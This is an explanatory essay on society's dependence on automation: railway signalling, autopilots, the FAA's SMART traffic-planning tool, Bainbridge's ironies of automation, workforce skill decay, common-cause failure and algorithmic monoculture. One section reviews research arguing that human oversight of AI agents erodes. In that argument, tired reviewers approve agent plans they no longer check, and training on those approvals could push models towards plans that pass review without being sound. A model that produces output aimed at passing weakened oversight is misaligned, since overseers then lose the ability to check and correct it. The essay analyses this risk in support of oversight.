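# Dependence on machines that run railways, aircraft and traffic systems, and what happens when general-purpose AI holds critical skills

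## What is handed over to machines, and what dependence means

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person used to do. Since the nineteenth century, railway signalling equipment has kept signallers from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. In 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an aircraft that held itself level, and the trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968. Factories automated welding, painting and process control in the decades that followed. Using machines to answer factual questions is more recent. Since the end of 2022, many people who would once have looked something up or asked a librarian have typed the question into ChatGPT or one of its rivals.

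Organisations do this because machines are often safer or cheaper, or can handle more traffic, and much of the time the decision is right. But the people who did the work then retire or fall out of practice, and services that used to fail separately come to depend on the same equipment. Reversing the change becomes slower and more expensive, sometimes to the point where nobody could seriously propose it.

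Nearly all experience of depending on machines comes from special-purpose ones, such as autopilots, which do one job. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and its developer supplies it to many users. Working out which lessons from special-purpose machines apply to general-purpose AI requires some definitions.

### The withdrawal test

A service depends on a machine, rather than merely using it, if it could not continue at an acceptable level were the machine withdrawn without notice. Two things mostly determine how much the service would lose and for how long: the fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that take over when the machine fails, and whether those people still have the critical skills, meaning the abilities without which an essential service stops or becomes unsafe.

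An airliner's autopilot holds height and heading and follows the route the pilots have entered. If it were switched off in one aircraft, the flight could continue because both pilots are trained to fly by hand. Switching it off in every airliner would cause larger losses. Most jets cruise between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft pass over one another 1,000 feet apart and the rules require automatic altitude-keeping. Without it, controllers would have to return to the older gap of 2,000 feet, which would leave room for fewer flights. Most landings in the thickest fog would also stop. Airlines would have to cut their timetables from the first day, and could keep up the reduced service for as long as their pilots can still fly well by hand for hours at a stretch. It would take careful testing to find out whether they can.

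Railway signalling is different because people cannot take over its work on a busy line. The system detects where the trains are, and its interlocking (the logic that refuses to set conflicting routes) clears a signal only when the line ahead is free. Without it, the signals go to red. Staff can still move trains, but a signaller must authorise each driver to pass the red signal at low speed, ready to stop short of any obstruction, and someone may have to walk out and secure the points by hand. This works on a quiet branch line, but on a metro with a train every two minutes it carries only a small fraction of the normal traffic. More trained staff could not close the gap, because people never did this work at that speed and density. The dependence is close to total and lasts until engineers restore the equipment. Railways accept it, reasonably enough, because the signals go to red when the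 equipment fails.

Losing the same machine can affect two users very differently. An AI answering service, for example, takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written answer. A student who loses it can turn to a search engine or a book, and loses a few minutes per question. A company that has dismissed its support staff and put the service on its help line loses the help line until it can hire and train people, which takes weeks or months.

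So whether a service depends on a machine can be judged only by looking at the service and its fallback as well as the machine. Dependence can also develop without anyone deciding on it. The company in the example used the answering service without depending on it until the company let its staff go.

The test has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to decide what counts as "acceptable". Aviation regulators do that in writing, but nobody does it for a student or a help line, and two honest observers can disagree about the result. Second, the test covers only cases in which the machine is plainly unavailable. A machine that keeps running but gives wrong answers may do more harm, because no one knows to start the fallback.

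### Three risks that come apart

Skill loss is the decline of people's abilities through disuse, or the absence of those abilities because newcomers never acquired them. Both kinds matter equally. A train driver who has not driven for ten years is rusty, whereas someone who joined after the trains were automated never learned to drive them.

Shared failure depends on how services are connected, and engineers have several terms for it. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole service. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same system and so share its errors.

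An outage in the north-eastern United States on 21 September 2026 shows how these differ. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that a circuit blew at an air traffic control facility in Philadelphia, and when officials tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it. Flights paused across the region, including at two New York airports. On that account, two unrelated faults coincided by bad luck. If the same crew had cut both lines, it would have been a common-cause failure. Controllers would have kept their skills in either case, so a failure can reach many airports at once without any loss of skill.

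In the reverse case, a hundred factories each run a different control system, and their operators have all forgotten how to run the plant by hand. The loss of skill is serious, but a breakdown stops only one factory.

The third risk is that reversal is difficult. Reversibility means whether a service can go back to running without the machine, how fast, and at what cost. It depends on more than whether staff have kept their skills. A metro that bought trains without drivers' cabs cannot simply put drivers back, even if it employs many on its other lines. Where skills have faded, reversibility can still be good if a fortnight in a simulator restores them.

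Arguments about automation often establish only one of three claims and assume the other two. The claims are that many services could fail at once, that nobody would be left who could take over, and that there would be no quick way to train people to do so. The remedies also differ. Regular practice helps prevent skill loss but doesn't protect services that rely on the same cable, and a second supplier protects against one supplier's outage but doesn't train any drivers. The worst case combines all three problems, but anyone arguing that it could happen has to demonstrate each step.

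### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

Systems differ greatly in how much of the work they leave to people. An advisory system makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. A supervised system does the task itself while a person watches and can step in, as pilots do with an autopilot. An autonomous system does the task with no one in position to step in quickly enough, though staff may monitor it remotely.

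Urban railways have the neatest scale for this, the grades of automation, or GoA, which run from 0 to 4.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Nothing that affects the driving | The driver drives on sight, as on a street tramway |
| GoA 1 | Stops the train if it passes a red signal or goes too fast | The driver does all the driving |
| GoA 2 | Drives from one station to the next | A driver in the cab gives the start command, usually works the doors, watches the track and takes over in a failure |
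| GoA 3 | Drives, with no driver in the cab | An attendant on board handles emergencies and often the doors |
| GoA 4 | Runs the train, doors included | Nobody needs to be on board; a control centre deals with disruptions |

The Victoria line runs at GoA 2, London's Docklands Light Railway at GoA 3 and the Copenhagen Metro at GoA 4. The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 matters most for dependence, because the person who can take over is no longer stationed in the cab. If the automation fails at GoA 2, a driver is already at the front of the train, whereas at GoA 4 someone has to get to the train first. Railways can move in either direction along the scale, as the Washington Metro has done between manual and automatic driving.

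A railway can depend heavily on machines even at a low grade of automation. On a GoA 1 line, a driver does everything, but the line still comes nearly to a halt without its signalling. Similarly, a system that only gives advice is in effect making the decisions if the person with the last word accepts every recommendation or can no longer work out an alternative.

### The FAA's SMART tool

The most prominent new advisory tool in these sectors in late 2026 is one for planning air traffic in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for the tool on 22 June. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the company will supply two connected products. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will be the new core system of the agency's national command centre,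 where managers balance the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is an enhancement within FMDS. The 12-year contract is worth about $875 million.

The FAA's SMART tool uses some 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions, to predict where traffic will build up. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the tool identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". These are clashes between plans, which SMART looks for before flights depart, rather than impending collisions. The fact sheet describes SMART as a planning layer alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations. FedScoop's *FAA unveils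 AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* states explicitly that improving safety is not its purpose, although the airlines' trade association has spoken of its potential to strengthen safety.

A prediction passes through several people before it affects a flight. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington review the output and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Reroutes then go to the airlines, which can also refuse them. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine "never makes a decision", which matches the published description of the procedure.

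The FAA switched on SMART for the three main Washington-area airports on 21 September, extended it to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and on 10 November announced its expansion to all 22 centres that handle en-route traffic. By then, according to the agency's own figures, it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The savings so far are small, since over fifty days this works out to between three and four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total.

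SMART reroutes seem to come in bursts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) cites Delta Air Lines' count of 29 Atlanta flights that took them around weather on 4 November. Delta also reported that FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. An acceptance rate of 86% could mean that the advice is good, or that managers approve most of it with little scrutiny. Readers would need the reasons for the eight refusals to tell which.

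By the withdrawal test, the FAA was using SMART in November 2026 but did not depend on it. Without the tool, traffic managers would have gone back to what they did in August, and some flights would have lost some minutes. Two things could change that within a few years. First, MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* explains that FMDS is due to replace the older traffic-flow system, and once the FAA retires that system, traffic managers will have less to go back to. Second, the FAA's fact sheet lists room for new airlines and cargo operators among the benefits. If those operators fill that room, the timetable will depend on the tool, and withdrawing it will mean cancelling flights, even though the tool only gives advice.

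SMART also raises a mild version of the monoculture question. One reason the FAA gives for the system is that airlines and the agency often plan from different data, and SMART offers them a single shared picture. That should remove a good deal of confusion, but it also removes a check, since two parties with separate forecasts will sometimes catch each other's mistakes. KUNR notes that Air Space Intelligence already sells a similar product, Flyways AI, to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. Whether this is a worry at all depends on how much the two products share internally, which is not public.

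The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in September and again in November that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. A representative of the flight dispatchers' union told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "we don't know yet."

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the tool. In their letter, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, they relayed claims that frontline staff had heard of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, to investigate the safety risk assessments for SMART and FMDS, the performance standards, the training, and the choice to start in Washington's crowded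 airspace. Transport officials maintain that testing and training came before the national expansion. According to AVweb, the announcement of that expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing or training.

One of their fears, raised in the request for an audit, is that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This looks misplaced, or at least badly worded, because hallucination usually refers to a language model's fluent inventions, and SMART is a forecasting system. Its forecasts can be wrong, but the immediate result of a bad congestion forecast is a delay or a wasted detour, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

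House Democrats later asked a better question. On 24 November, two dozen of them asked what redundancies exist if SMART itself fails, which is in effect the withdrawal test, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. A nationwide ground stop had occurred eleven days earlier, though the FAA has ruled out any part for SMART in it. The lawmakers asked for an answer by the end of the month.

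### Where general-purpose models are in use

SMART is a special-purpose tool and an older kind of software than ChatGPT. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. There is little evidence of general-purpose models at the FAA. The agency's public inventory of AI uses once mentioned ChatGPT for writing software, but staff later removed the entry. When FedScoop asked about it for *In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges*, neither the FAA nor its parent department would give details.

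AI's role in writing software deserves attention because it is easy to overlook. In 2023, Siemens and Microsoft announced an assistant that uses OpenAI's models to draft and debug code for factory controllers. The model helps an engineer write the code, but the machinery doesn't need the model once the code is installed, so production would continue if the model were withdrawn. However, engineers who had come to rely on the assistant to understand the code might be less able to change it later.

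General-purpose models have gone furthest in answering services, because there the model is the product. The model also acts alone, since no person reads its answer before the user does. The user is the only check, and often asked because they didn't know the answer.

On the roads, the line between special-purpose and general-purpose systems is less clear. In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published research on EMMA, a driving model built from Google's general-purpose model Gemini. Waymo presented EMMA as research, not as the software in its taxis. But a general model adapted to a single job may keep faults from the original model, even though it is special-purpose in use. Other companies may have adapted the same model, so their systems could share those faults.

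Railway signalling interlockings normally have to meet the strictest grade of safety integrity, which allows at most about one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation, or one in some 11,000 years. It is hard to see how anyone could show today that a language model meets that standard. This is a reason to expect such models in timetabling, maintenance and passenger information well before they set routes for trains, though it doesn't rule out that some are already used closer to signalling.

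The published accounts of SMART do not describe any general-purpose model that controls aircraft movement. They cover only one tool in one country, so they do not show whether such models control trains, cars or factory machinery elsewhere. The broader claim that no general-purpose model controls safety-critical movement anywhere remains unproven.

The withdrawal test is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to an autopilot or an interlocking, where one can list what stops. A model that supports a help line, an engineer's coding assistant and a search engine would disappear from all three on the same day, and some of those services may be fallbacks for one another. A company that loses its help line might send customers to the search engine, which would fail to answer them because it relied on the same model.

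## The theory of skill loss under automation

People are a useful fallback only if they can still do the job when the machine stops. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why they may not be able to. It deals mainly with process industries, such as chemicals and power, and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

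### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with machines. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually checking that the machine is working properly and taking over when it isn't.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires practised manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Novices overcorrect, and the output swings above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so experts who have spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like beginners. When the output starts to swing, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was wrong. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has already happened,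 so they need more skill than they would on an ordinary shift.

Operators also have to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they learn how a plant behaves only by trying things and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. When a machine takes over the routine work, operators lose the practice that prepared them for the rare, hard cases still left to them.

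Monitoring the machine is also hard. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operators do, yet it asks the operators to judge whether those decisions are right.

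The damage can take a long time to show. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day, supervised by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If that is right, ten years of smooth recoveries early in a plant's life would overstate how well it will perform later, because they depend partly on staff who learned the job by hand and will be replaced by people who did not.

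Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if management rejects that idea. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She also recommends that the machine stop the process automatically where doing so is cheap and simple. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea to the training and procedures that safety engineers prescribe as cures.

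Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A manager who sets the training budget by how often staff intervene will spend the least on these systems.

The paper cites experiments on attention and control but has no measurements of the same operators before and after automation. It gives good reasons to expect skill loss but doesn't estimate its size or speed. Later simulator work suggests that the loss varies by skill, since airline pilots seem to keep their hand-flying better than the thinking that goes with it.

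### Rusty, untrained or out of the loop

Bainbridge's operators can fail for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Some people could once do the job but have lost skill through lack of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research on skill retention and reports that mental and accuracy-based skills fade faster than physical ones. The remedy is to repeat the practice before too much of the skill has faded.

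Others never learned the skill, so a refresher course can't help them. They need full training, somewhere to do it, and a teacher who knows the work. The teacher may be hardest to find, because much skill is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words and newcomers learn it by working beside them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds an economic model of this kind of learning. In the model, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately but can slow later growth by moving novices away from the best experts, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The effect on growth reverses if automation lets each top expert take on more novices. Ide acknowledges that direct evidence of novices moving in these ways is still scarce.

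The third group has the skill but has lost track of what is happening, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no such time. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the effect with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system (a program built on specialists' knowledge). When the system failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The most likely cause was that people had been receiving information passively instead of working with it.

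More training would do little for that group. They need time to catch up, displays that show how the situation developed, or a continuing share of the live decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, explored the last option by splitting control between person and computer in different ways. None of this helps if a fault develops within seconds. Bainbridge argues that such a fault needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

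A simple trial would help to tell the three problems apart. Operators would get half an hour with the displays before taking control. If they then perform well, they had lacked awareness of the situation. If they still struggle but recover after a few days in a simulator, they were rusty. If the simulator doesn't help either, they probably never had the skill. Operators will often have more than one of these problems, and some will have both the skill and the awareness but defer to the machine anyway. This is automation bias, which Gan and Gan rightly treat as a separate problem because training and instructions have not prevented it.

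### How long the first generation lasts

A workforce loses its manual experience slowly after automation. Suppose a railway automates all its driving on one day. The number of staff stays constant, 5% leave each year at random, and their replacements never drive by hand. After *t* years, the share of staff with manual experience is 0.95 to the power *t*. If the longest-serving staff always leave first, as when people mostly leave by retiring, every leaver is a former manual driver until none remain, and the share falls by five percentage points a year.

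| Years after automation | Share with manual experience, random departures | Share with manual experience, longest-serving leave first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 14 | 49% | 30% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |
| 30 | 21% | 0% |

The two columns are almost the same for the first five years, so a manager who looked only at the early figures could not tell which case applied. After 20 years, one column shows a third of the staff and the other shows nobody.

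The percentages also don't show how much manual experience the remaining veterans have. If drivers leave at random, the remaining veterans are a fair sample of the original drivers, but if the longest-serving leave first, the veterans still there after 14 years had driven by hand for at most six years when the machines arrived.

The 49% figure overstates the share of workers who could take over, because those people have not driven for 14 years. If each of them also lost a tenth of their remaining skill every year (a rate made up for illustration), the workforce would have about 11% of its original manual ability left. If two people are paired at random to staff a control room, the probability that neither has ever worked manually is 26% after 14 years and 62% after 30, assuming random departures.

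Real workforces differ from both columns. New recruits often quit sooner than settled staff, which slows the decline, and a company can hire experienced people from elsewhere as long as other companies still train them. A railway that automates one line at a time keeps manual drivers on the rest. The calculation applies best where a whole sector automates at about the same time and nobody arranges practice.

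### Who pays for a skill that is rarely used

An employer who understands this may still decide not to pay for practice. Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms train too little because trained workers can leave for another employer. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) describes how Gary Becker changed the argument in 1964 by separating skills that are useful in only one firm from general skills, which other employers can also use. On Becker's account, a firm in a competitive labour market never pays for general skills, because it would then have to raise the worker's wage by the full value of those skills or lose the worker. But workers gain that value themselves, so they have good reason to pay for the training, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. There need then be no shortage of training unless workers cannot borrow.

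Skill in operating widely used equipment by hand is general in this sense. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of a printing machine, which is of little use outside printing but is owned by many firms in the industry. But Becker's solution works poorly for a fallback skill. Workers accept low pay during training because they expect the skill to earn them more later. If employers automate the work and pay no premium for being able to do it by hand, workers have no reason to accept low pay while they learn.

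Firms do sometimes pay for general training, contrary to Becker's prediction. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a 1991 survey of German apprenticeships in which, even on very conservative assumptions, firms with more than 500 employees bore a net cost of about 7,500 marks a year for each apprentice. Firms can do this because labour markets are imperfect. Changing jobs is costly, so a firm can pay trained workers less than they produce and recover some of what it spent on training them. But those apprentices learned skills that their employers used every day, and a skill kept for emergencies brings in no such return in an ordinary year.

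Imperfect markets do not ensure enough training either. Acemoglu (1997), in *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market*, shows that investment in general skills is too low because future employers capture part of the gain. Moen and Rosen, in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, reply that the distortion disappears if firms and workers can coordinate efficiently, for example through long-term contracts. Such coordination might address the risk of losing staff to a rival, but it would not account for benefits to companies and passengers who are not parties to the contract.

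An operator may stop paying for manual practice when some of the benefits go to other companies. Suppose it costs a rail operator €10,000 a year to keep one controller in manual practice. On average, the practice saves the operator €6,000 in outage losses and saves other companies on the same network €9,000, because their trains keep moving too. The sector as a whole saves €15,000, but the operator is €4,000 worse off, so it has a reason to stop the practice even if it plans for the long term.

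Gan and Gan show that practice can also stop inside a single organisation, with no rival to poach its staff. Their model has human reviewers and an automated checker looking for the same errors. Write *m* for the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* for human skill and *G* for the precision of the checker. Their key condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial K\,\partial G} > 0$$

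which means that each extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors as the checker improves. In their model this always holds if the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. Under stricter limits, skill and a better checker can reinforce each other over part of the range.

In a numerical illustration based on assumptions rather than data from a real workplace, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for the one with the weakest. It also gives up routine practice. When the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker, which kept practising. The gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. The best checker still leaves the organisation better off on average, because it lowers the minimum expected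 cost, but less protected at the start of an outage. Keeping staff good enough to catch at least half of the errors during any outage would add about 15% to the organisation's costs.

Promising to retrain people later does not fill this gap. If new training takes four periods to take effect and a tenth of existing skill disappears each period, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with 1.372 units.

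### The calculator objection

People have lost many skills to machines without regretting it. Lift attendants once had to stop the car level with the floor by hand, and almost nobody wants people to keep practising this in case the automatic controls fail. Arithmetic is the usual example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites one of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. We can infer little from that result about any particular job skill, but it is evidence against the idea that relying on machines makes people generally less capable.

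The calculator studies support only a narrower version of the objection. In the older of the two analyses, by Hembree and Dessart, pupils used calculators alongside ordinary lessons, so they were still learning arithmetic. Even then, sustained use in the fourth grade seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

Still, the objection is right about many cases. A lost skill will probably not be missed if the machine is reliable, a replacement is easy to get, and nobody needs the old skill to tell whether the machine is working. Calculators meet all three conditions. They almost never get a sum wrong, every phone has one, and anyone in doubt can check the answer on a second device. Lifts do well too, because passengers can see whether the car has stopped level, and the expertise needed to maintain a lift is different from the attendant's.

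Satellite navigation is reliable on most days, but jamming can disable every receiver in a strait at once, so a spare receiver is not an adequate backup. An automated chemical plant may run for years without trouble and still need someone who can recognise a strange reading. Losing that expertise also weakens the claim that the plant is reliable, because it becomes harder to check whether the automation still works as well as it did.

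General-purpose AI does not meet these conditions for every task. It may come close to a calculator when it corrects spelling or does routine translation between familiar languages. But in a legal argument or a change to a signalling database, a fluent wrong answer can look right to anyone without the expertise to check it. Better models will make such mistakes rarer, which strengthens the objection but also makes Gan and Gan's problem worse, because reviewers will have had less practice when they encounter the remaining mistakes.

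### When the machine takes over judgement

The operators Bainbridge described lost practice at controlling a plant but were still expected to think about it. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, can take over much of the thinking as well. Margondai and colleagues write that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI composes for them. They call this a hypothesis with limited early support. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, make a similar distinction but see the danger in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over evaluation without working out what they should still do themselves.

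Bainbridge anticipated some of this. She warned that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent", and that they cannot properly check decisions that were given to the computer because human judgement was not good enough. If mental skills fade faster than physical ones, as the retention research suggests, her argument should apply more strongly to AI agents than it did to process controllers.

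*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. Over time, users approve more requests and pay less attention to them. They also do less of the underlying work, which makes them less able to spot a bad plan.

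Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train models on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training can push the next model towards smooth, oversimplified plans that are even harder to check. An ordinary autopilot does not change when its pilot stops paying attention. The loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not measure it.

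The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They draw on interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and on developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration. This evidence is informative about attention and deference during the work, but much less so about whether people could do the work unaided a year later. They also cite a brain-recording study of people writing essays with a language model, but it offers little support. According to Margondai and colleagues, that study had 54 participants and had not been peer reviewed, and a critique of its analysis has since been published.

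Other work from 2026 adds little data. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists "capability erosion" among six kinds of risk, but it synthesises earlier literature. Gan and Gan find the closest evidence in medicine, in an observational study of colonoscopy where doctors' unaided detection fell after AI assistance became routine. They conclude that no evidence yet isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided ability. Testing for such an effect would require recording what people do at work and then repeatedly assessing them without the machine.

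Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That difference is real, but it shows only that the new task is harder, not that people will fail to learn it. Their case is stronger against the suggestion that agents should explain themselves better. An explanation helps a reviewer who knows enough to find any flaw in it, and they argue that this knowledge will fade.

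The problem of newcomers never learning a skill may carry over most directly to AI agents, because it only requires agents to do the work beginners used to learn from. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, recommends that agents handle routine triage, log analysis and preliminary review while people settle ambiguities and judge outcomes. It also warns that automation can leave people with the difficult cases but without the practice needed to handle them. Many junior engineers learn what a failing system looks like by doing triage and log analysis, so a company that follows the recommendation will need another way to teach them.

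## The theory of shared failure

Staff who have kept all their skills can still lose a service if the machine and its backup fail together, or if a whole fleet of machines needs their help at once. The nuclear industry took up the first problem early. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

### Why a second machine may add little

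Suppose a service has two machines and stops only if both are down. Each is down with probability *p* when needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure makes the other's no more likely, the chance of losing both is *p* × *p*. With *p* = 0.001, that is one in a million. If the failures are linked so that one makes the other more likely, the chance of losing both is higher and the backup helps less.

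Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. Two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share, or because someone miscalibrated both. Coupling factors are mostly similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For instance, the UK's flight-planning system and its backup ran the same software, and in August 2023 both stopped while processing the same flight plan.

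Engineers most often put a number on this with the beta-factor model. For two machines it gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

Here *P*(both fail) is the probability that both machines are down when needed, and *p* is the probability that a given machine is. β is the fraction of a machine's failures whose cause also disables the other. The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide.

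With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The service fails about once in 10,000 demands, roughly a hundred times as often as it would if the machines failed independently. Adding a third identical machine would shrink only the second term, reducing the probability of failure by less than 1%. Lowering β to 0.01 would reduce it by a factor of about nine.

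A β of 0.1 is not a pessimistic choice. A checklist of about 40 questions in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of safety systems, and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found values of 11% to 20%, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The highest figure, for fire dampers, is based on only 44 dangerous failures, and results varied a lot between installations, but the values for every equipment group were higher than the handbook's.

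The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every machine at once. In Rausand's example of damp air in a room full of gas detectors, the detectors might fail months apart, leaving time to notice the problem.

People make an attractive second channel because they share few coupling factors with a machine. A software fault that stops an autopilot does not affect the pilot's ability to fly manually. But a person's failure probability is far above 0.001 for most tasks, and it rises as skill fades. A power cut can also disable both the machine and the screens that its human replacement needs.

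### Perrow's tightly coupled systems

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that backups could make some technologies safe. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly, with little slack for stopping it. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* stresses that the resulting accidents come from unlucky combinations and cannot be attributed to the failure of individual parts.

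Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever their operators do. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he accepted that they might be rare. He also warned that each new safeguard adds parts and connections, which create new ways to fail. A test of safety equipment helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

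A late train on a quiet branch line can wait in a passing loop while staff resolve the problem, but on a metro with a train every two minutes, one stopped train holds up the next almost at once. The metro is more tightly coupled, though its trains can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

The main criticism of Perrow, made in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, is that he recognised the difficulties but was unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them. His own account of air traffic control supports this criticism, since he thought better organisation and technical fixes had reduced both complexity and coupling there. The theory is also hard to test because it gives no accident rate, so thirty safe years do not count against it.

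The theory remains useful for finding weak points, because it helps analysts see where trouble would spread and how long staff would have to respond. Services that use the same language model are connected through it, and that connection may not appear on any of their operators' diagrams.

### The monoculture argument

Computer security experts borrowed the term "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. The worry used to be about shocks of that kind, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a system can do harm without such a shock, even when the shared system is better than anything its users had before.

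In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms get the same list. They hire in random order. If both use the vendor, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the next, so neither hires an excellent candidate whom the algorithm has wrongly placed fifth. If the firms rank separately, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently.

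Two firms hiring from the same pool can each do better by using the same ranking algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. For any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm must do better when the rival choosing before it has a less accurate ranking, and so leaves more good candidates behind.

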